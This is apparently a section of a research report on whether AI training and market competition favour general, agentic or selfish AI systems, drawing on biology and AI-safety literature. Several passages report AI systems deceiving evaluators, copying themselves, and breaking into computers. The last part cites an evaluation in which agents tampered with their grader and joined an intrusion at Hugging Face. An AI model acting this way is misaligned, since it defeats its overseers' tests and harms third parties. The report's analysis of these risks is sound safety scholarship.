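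Selective breeding is in some ways a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers, like breeders, choose both the environment and the standard of success. Dog breeders selected for behavior they liked, not for general fitness. Breeding can also shrink brains, as it did in cattle. By this analogy, whether training produces a general agent depends largely on whether developers reward one. But breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter toward the chosen standard.

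Defenders of the original argument can accept this and still point out that choosing a task doesn't determine how a system will perform it. A developer who rewards correct paths through a maze may get a system that has memorized the turns or one that can solve mazes in general, and both would score perfectly in training.

### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* what an agent must have learned if it can already achieve many different goals.

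They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state and could eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent counts as general up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less,

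the agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance

This condition is called a regret bound because regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, a general agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. The definition applies regardless of how the agent works or was trained.

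Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out how its environment behaves. For example, suppose a robot succeeds 30 percent of the time when it tries to climb a slippery ramp. Its goal is to press a red or a blue button and then try the ramp ten times, with *k* or fewer successes if it pressed red, or more than *k* if it pressed blue.

| *k* | Chance of achieving the goal after red | Chance of achieving the goal after blue | Best choice |
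|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect agent switches from blue to red when *k* reaches 3, which shows that the ramp works about three times in ten. We can infer this from the robot's choices alone, without examining its internals. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a complete set of transition probabilities, which is a world model because it predicts how the environment responds to actions.

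An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point, but the error is limited. If the true probability is P, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the ramp, with δ at 0.1, this is about 0.22 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.007 for depth 10,001. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities. An agent whose goals concern only the next step is an exception, because it needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, we can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from its choices.

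They also tested the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the definition. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half. At one half, an agent only has to do half as well as the best, and the robot could do that without knowing anything about the ramp, because tossing a coin between red and blue would achieve its goal half the time. Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't have to succeed at every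 possible goal of a given depth, only at those that offer a choice between two alternatives.

These theorems show what a general agent must contain if one exists, but not that training will produce one or that the agent will use its world model to plan. In Yudkowsky and Soares's town, if Alice had memorized all 870 routes, someone could reconstruct much of the map from them, even if she had never thought of the town as a whole and lacked the understanding that makes Beth flexible.

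"General" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this report. The agent can achieve many goals in one environment, which might have only 20 states, but it may be unable to learn about a new environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect.

They suggest that their theorem could explain how animals evolved many sophisticated abilities without any special social or environmental pressure. An animal that had to achieve long sequences of goals at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a world model, which could also support planning, imagination and reasoning about others. But this assumes that selection already favored success at long and varied goals. Many animals do well without pursuing such goals, and biologists who invoke diet or social life are trying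 to explain why pursuing them became worthwhile in only some lineages.

### Evidence from current models

Language models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, as we would expect if training produces general ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in scores across standard benchmarks. That is far more than in any of the animal studies, but the models also differed enormously in size and in how much text they were trained on. A larger model trained on more text will know more law and more chemistry even if the two are unrelated. As with g in animals, we can't tell from correlated scores whether there is one broad ability or many narrow ones that improve together.

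Training a model on one subject and testing it on others is more informative. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of the ones that were good at mathematics had not made similar gains in other domains. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, also improved the model's performance in other domains, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse in them.

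The same subject matter can produce a broader or narrower system, depending on the training method. The model was small by current standards and had already learned about the other domains from text. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to use that knowledge better, rather than to learn an unfamiliar domain from scratch.

How well an ability transfers from one task to another should depend on how much the tasks have in common. The article *General intelligence* compares two extremes. A system that can drive blue cars needs almost nothing more to drive red ones, but a system that plays tic-tac-toe is far from being able to do everything a person can. Most pairs of skills fall between these extremes, and it's hard to tell from the outside how much they share.

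An optimization process also leaves a system much better at some things than others, depending on what the process worked on. *General intelligence* notes that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much simpler. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on movement and hardly any on mathematics. Language models have roughly the opposite profile because they learn mostly from text. They can prove new theorems, but text contains little of the practice that teaches a child to walk.

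Uneven abilities don't rule out general intelligence, since human abilities are uneven too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 contrasted narrow skills with enough general intelligence "to substitute for humans across the board". A system could fall short of that demanding standard in a few domains and still be more general than any animal. The results for language models suggest that abilities can extend beyond the tasks developers trained for directly, but that how far they extend depends on the training method.

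### Breadth before agency

Goal-directed behavior is old and common in animals. Even Fabre's least flexible wasp pursued a goal, and far simpler animals find food and avoid danger. Broad intelligence came hundreds of millions of years later and in very few lineages. Evolution therefore produced general intelligence by broadening the abilities of animals that already had goals.

Language models became general before they became goal-directed, the reverse of the order in animals. Early models could continue a text on almost any subject, but they did nothing between requests and barely pursued goals over many steps. Developers later trained them to use tools and carry out long tasks. Few people would have predicted this from the biological record, in which every intelligent animal is also an agent.

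A language model may need to represent goals to predict what people with goals will write. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system able to reason about human planning could reuse the same mechanisms to make its own plans. But a system can represent a state of mind without having it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and they make the same point about friendliness. By the same reasoning, learning to imitate goal-directed people doesn't by itself make a model goal-directed.

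The early language models therefore count against the idea that broad knowledge automatically brings agency. They don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim is about systems that can do sufficiently difficult things. Writing a large program or running an experiment takes many steps, some of which will fail, and a system that can't keep working toward the result won't finish. Training on such tasks rewards agency directly, much as training on varied text rewards breadth. Later models did become more agentic as developers trained them this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that, but so would anyone who knew the models were being trained to finish long tasks.

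Unlike natural selection, developers can build, and have built, systems with broad knowledge that only answer questions. Most developers went on to build agents as well, more because customers will pay for them than because of gradient descent.

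## Whether competition among developers and AI systems favors general agents

Customers select among AI products, in a loose sense, by paying for some and not others. Products that sell attract investment and successors. AI systems could also copy themselves with variations, and the variants that were copied most would become the most common. These two processes can favor different traits. A company would probably drop a model that ignored instructions, but a program that spread between servers without permission might spread faster by ignoring them.

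People who expect competition to shape AI predict that it will become more general and more agentic, and also that it will become selfish, meaning that it keeps itself running or spreads in ways that harm people. Neither outcome requires the other. A computer virus does harm by spreading but can do little else, while a capable assistant could plan a month of work and still let its owner switch it off.

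### Agents, tools and services

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, made the best-known case that markets favor agency, well before companies sold language-model agents. Gwern expects agent AIs, which act on information themselves, to outcompete tool AIs, which only supply it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route.

First, people slow machines down. Suppose an AI takes 10 minutes to prepare an order and a person takes another 10 to approve it. Making the AI ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, and no further speedup can bring it below 10. Removing the approval step as well cuts the total to 1 minute. The faster the AI, the more a company gains by removing the person. People can also introduce mistakes. Gwern reports that in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, victories from about 2007 increasingly came from human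 errors on the other side, including misclicks.

Gwern's second reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run will learn more from the same resources. There is also a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. But the proof ignores the resources that an agent's extra abilities require. The same reasoning would imply that a larger brain is never a disadvantage, because an animal could leave the extra neurons idle, but idle neurons still use energy. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

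In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected developers to automate one task after another and end up with a comprehensive set of AI services, including services that develop new services. The whole set would be generally intelligent, but no single system in it would need to be a general agent, and agents would be one kind of product among others. Drexler argued that optimization sharpens a system's focus on its task, that broad capabilities are best built by combining focused ones, and that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

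These forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest, since Drexler never denied that agents would sell. The main disagreement is about how many decisions customers want to hand over. Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) points out that large organizations already assign planning, choosing, carrying out and monitoring to different people. AI could take over much of the work in each role while people kept making the choices. Gwern would answer that a rival that doesn't wait for people to decide will be faster. That argument is strong for high-speed trading but weak for building a bridge, where approval takes up little of the total time.

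Language models don't fit either forecast neatly. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought the abstract model still fitted "quite well", but admitted that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. One language model can translate, write code and explain a contract, so a company doesn't need a separate model for each service. But many applications now combine several models, each with its own function, much as Drexler expected.

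### What companies now sell

Companies clearly think agents are worth selling. Fortune reports that OpenAI has opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. Meta sells a rival called Muse. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

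Gwern predicted this, and so did Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of their online supplement, they write that labs make AI agentic because it makes business sense. The launches are weaker evidence about how much control people will hand over, because customers can open an account and then ignore it, and an agent that asks before every purchase is closer to Drexler's picture than to Gwern's. Better evidence would be the share of actions that customers let their agents take without approval, and whether that share is rising.

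Cheap, weaker models are also competing. Meta's Muse Ember scores 36 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests from several fields (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, November 2026). The larger Muse Wonder scores 44 but costs about 50 times as much per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

A simple calculation shows when the cheaper model is the better choice. Suppose a weak model costs 1 cent per task and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a strong one costs 50 cents and succeeds 95 percent of the time. If each failure costs F dollars to put right, the weak model is cheaper overall when

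0.01 + 0.20 × F < 0.50 + 0.05 × F

which holds when F is below about $3.27. That could be true of sorting email and is unlikely to be true of filing a tax return. Larger brains evolve under the same kind of condition.

Stronger models have a larger advantage on agentic tasks because errors accumulate over many steps. If a task has 20 steps and every one must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 82 percent of tasks, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes only 36 percent. Demand for agents therefore creates demand for reliable models, although a model could be very reliable within only one narrow field.

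### Are cheap models like small-brained animals?

Cheap models may last, as mice have, because many niches don't reward more intelligence. Competition among AI systems differs from natural selection in other ways, most of which favor generality.

Cheap models are general-purpose too, including Muse Ember, which scores below Wonder across a range of subjects. Each raven has to grow and feed its own brain, but a company can spread the cost of training a model over every copy and customer, so breadth adds little to the price of each use. If training a model costs $1 billion and its copies complete a trillion tasks, training adds a tenth of a cent to each task.

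Cheap models also depend on expensive ones more than small-brained animals depend on large-brained ones; mice, for example, would survive if every ape died out. Meta develops both Wonder and Ember, and developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation.

Customers can also switch between models, sending routine questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model, so both kinds can stay in use within the same market. An ape, by contrast, has to feed the same brain whether it is solving a puzzle or sleeping.

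The most important difference is that the cheapest models keep improving. Today's low-cost models can do things that no model could do at any price a few years ago. By McShea's test, a rising minimum is a sign of a driven trend, and the cause here is fairly clear. Developers copy one another's methods and retire old products. Drexler observes that bats will never share the wings that birds evolved, but AI teams can adopt a competitor's published improvement at once. The survival of cheap models shows that buyers don't always pay for the most intelligence available, but not that competition leaves a stable place for narrow or unintelligent models, as evolution has for bacteria and mussels.

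### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

The argument that selection among AI systems favors selfishness comes mainly from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he predicts that competition between corporations and between militaries will lead people to give agents more and more human roles, and that selection will then favor agents that deceive others and gain power.

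Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: members of a population vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three, because many systems exist, some do better than others, and developers reuse the features of the successful ones. In nature, selection for helping others usually depends on kinship or on being helped in return. Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people from AI that surpassed them at everything.

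*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "selfish" broadly. It counts an AI as selfish if the AI helps people build AI that is more intelligent but happens to be harder to understand, because that reduces human control. The AI doesn't need to want anything. But by this standard, almost any product is selfish if its buyers tolerate a dangerous flaw. This makes the prediction that AI will be selfish easier to fulfill and less informative about whether AI will resist being switched off.

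### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet many breeds are meek because breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and feral if it escapes that control. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 produced it by competing in the wild.

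Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selection by people has no built-in tendency toward selfishness. They agree with Hendrycks that AI which copied itself without supervision and competed for computing power would probably evolve to preserve itself and seek dominance.

They also deny that a ruthless market amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Hendrycks had also acknowledged aviation's safety record. But plane crashes are easy to notice, while a customer may never learn that an AI system misled its evaluators, so market pressure is a less reliable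 check on that flaw.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and even its designers can't fully explain how it works. They reply that breeders also knew nothing about genes for most of history. But they also note that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident, so a breeder can control reproduction completely and still get a harmful trait that nobody selected.

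The domestication argument also doesn't count against the other prediction, that competition favors general agents. Breeders can select for intelligence and initiative, as developers do. If Boudry and Friederich are right, competition could still produce very general agents, but they would be more like sheepdogs, which are bred to work for people, than like wolves.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In their breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, while in their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, a computer simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small existing ecosystem. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites that exploited other parasites. The programs were far too simple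 to count as intelligent, so selfish replication doesn't require general intelligence. Müller and colleagues therefore think that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reached human-level ability, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes.

They think domestication offers false reassurance. In passages Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control animals through superior cognitive ability. They add that nobody is in overall charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and a platform may select for addictiveness even if the original developer selected for docility.

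Boudry answers that breeding is still breeding when many people do it. Countless farmers with different aims produced the world's crops and dogs, and diverse aims make it less likely that every lineage will evolve in the same dangerous direction. On control, he points out that chess programs have become far stronger than their opponents without becoming harder to manage. This example is weak because a chess program can affect only the game, while the systems that worry Müller and colleagues can write code and use the internet.

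The two sides also disagree about how close existing methods are to an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as a small step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is still a form of breeding because people chose the tests, which seems right.

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to the journal *PNAS* in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, and that no practical amount of testing will reveal every rare failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into vulnerable computers and copied themselves there. They say that evolution didn't produce these abilities. Still, a system that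 can copy itself has one of the abilities it would need to go feral.

Müller and colleagues expect that if an AI escaped, attempts to remove it would favor the variants hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under complete central control. Rana and Singh (2026) reply in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require such control.

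### When AI designs its successors

Neither side had a mathematical theory of the case in between, where AI systems design their successors but people decide which ones to run. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) provides one, in which a system's fitness is the amount of computing power people give to its descendants.

In biology, if offspring were exact copies of their parents, average fitness could never fall. Suppose half the members of a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three, so the average is 2. In the next generation, three quarters of the population leave three, and the average rises to 2.5. Mutation weakens this guarantee. Harris's model removes the guarantee entirely, because an AI may design a successor that has little in common with it, so a line of AI systems could in principle design worse and worse successors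 forever.

Long-run success depends instead on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, roughly the average growth rate of a system's line of descent. Suppose one system triples its share of computing power in the first generation but designs successors that only hold steady, while another holds steady at first but designs successors that double their share every generation. After five generations, the first line has grown threefold and the second sixteenfold. This kind of selection rewards skill at designing AI. Harris doesn't argue that it rewards generality. Whether it does would depend on what people chose to measure.

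Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. The second condition stops a good design from being lost.

An AI system's high fitness is good for people only if they reward the right thing. If a system can raise its score by deceiving evaluators, selection favors deception as well as real ability. A system with 75 points of real ability that gains another 10 through deception will beat an honest one with 80. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on doing so. That is true of most conversations with customers, but not of the tests that developers use to decide which model to keep. Boudry also notes that labs retrain models that behave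 deceptively, but they can do this only when they notice the deception.

Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks rather than relying on human judgment. An October 2026 experiment shows that an objective measure is not enough.

### A market of language-model agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let 20 agents compete for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. In every round, each agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

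Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other they paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, with no fine for wrong answers. Bankrupt agents left the market. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model write a variation of that agent's prompt. The agents never learned the rules or their own results, so they could not plan around them.

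A third condition had no payments at all. Two agents chosen at random left each round, and randomly chosen survivors supplied the prompts for their replacements. Like the random runs in PolyWorld, this showed how much would change without selection. Averages over ten runs of each condition were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
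|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The market that charged for tokens produced agents that were cheap but nearly always wrong, even though wrong answers were not rewarded. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so selection for brevity reduced accuracy by removing the working. One evolved prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

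Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, by 29 points, compared with 57 points in the market that fined errors. The neutral rise could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or it may be that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. If so, selection caused only about half of the improvement in the market that fined errors. The collapse in accuracy is more clearly due to selection, because accuracy rose in the neutral condition.

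Pilgrim and colleagues think the silent calculators resemble Hendrycks's selfish AI because they prosper while providing a useless service, but no agent pursued its own interest. The experiment was also a breeder scenario by Boudry's definition, since the researchers wrote the rules and controlled reproduction. It supports the worry that breeding can go wrong, but provides little evidence about AI going feral.

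The experiment's result resembles that of the fruit flies that became worse learners as they adapted to poor food. When thinking uses a scarce resource and mistakes have no consequences, selection favors less thinking. Real customers would abandon a calculator that was right 10 percent of the time, but they may not notice a bad summary of a report they haven't read. But only the prompts evolved, while the underlying model stayed equally capable, so the experiment can't show whether competition would produce more or less general models.

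### Selection for helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which selection can also favor AI that helps people. In the model, an aligned AI uses some of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed AI uses all of them to copy itself. Aligned AI copies itself more slowly, but selection can still favor it because systems in the same lineage share software and hardware. One fault can therefore disable nearly all of them at once, and they may then need people to restore them.

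Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. In a normal year, each self-directed system becomes three and each aligned one merely replaces itself. In a year with a major failure, people restore all the aligned systems but only a fifth of the self-directed ones:

| Aligned share of the lineage | Growth in a normal year | Growth in a failure year | Growth over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 3 | × 0.2 | × 0.6 |
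| Half | × 2 | × 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| All | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

If the two kinds of year alternate, the purely self-directed lineage shrinks and the purely aligned one stays the same size. Only the mixed one grows, partly because alignment limits its losses in bad years.

The insurance gives no advantage if people can't tell the two kinds apart and so restore both equally, or if AI can recover without help. Suppose 80 percent of self-directed systems can survive a failure year by repairing themselves. A purely self-directed lineage then grows 2.4-fold over the two years and the half-aligned one only 1.8-fold, so selection now removes alignment. A growing AI population can have a similar effect by spreading limited human help over more systems.

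People may also stop checking, because each person who takes the trouble to reward helpful AI bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. Strong penalties for bad behavior can favor AI that hides what it does. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This shows that current agents can try to get around their evaluator, although the behavior didn't evolve over generations of competing agents.

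Lo and Zhao don't predict that selection will make AI more general, but their model suggests how more general AI and self-directed AI could be connected. The need for people keeps self-directed AI in check, and general agents can do more for themselves. An agent that buys groceries with its owner's card is far from independent. But renting servers, installing software and paying bills are ordinary business tasks, and companies have good commercial reasons to sell agents that can do all of them.
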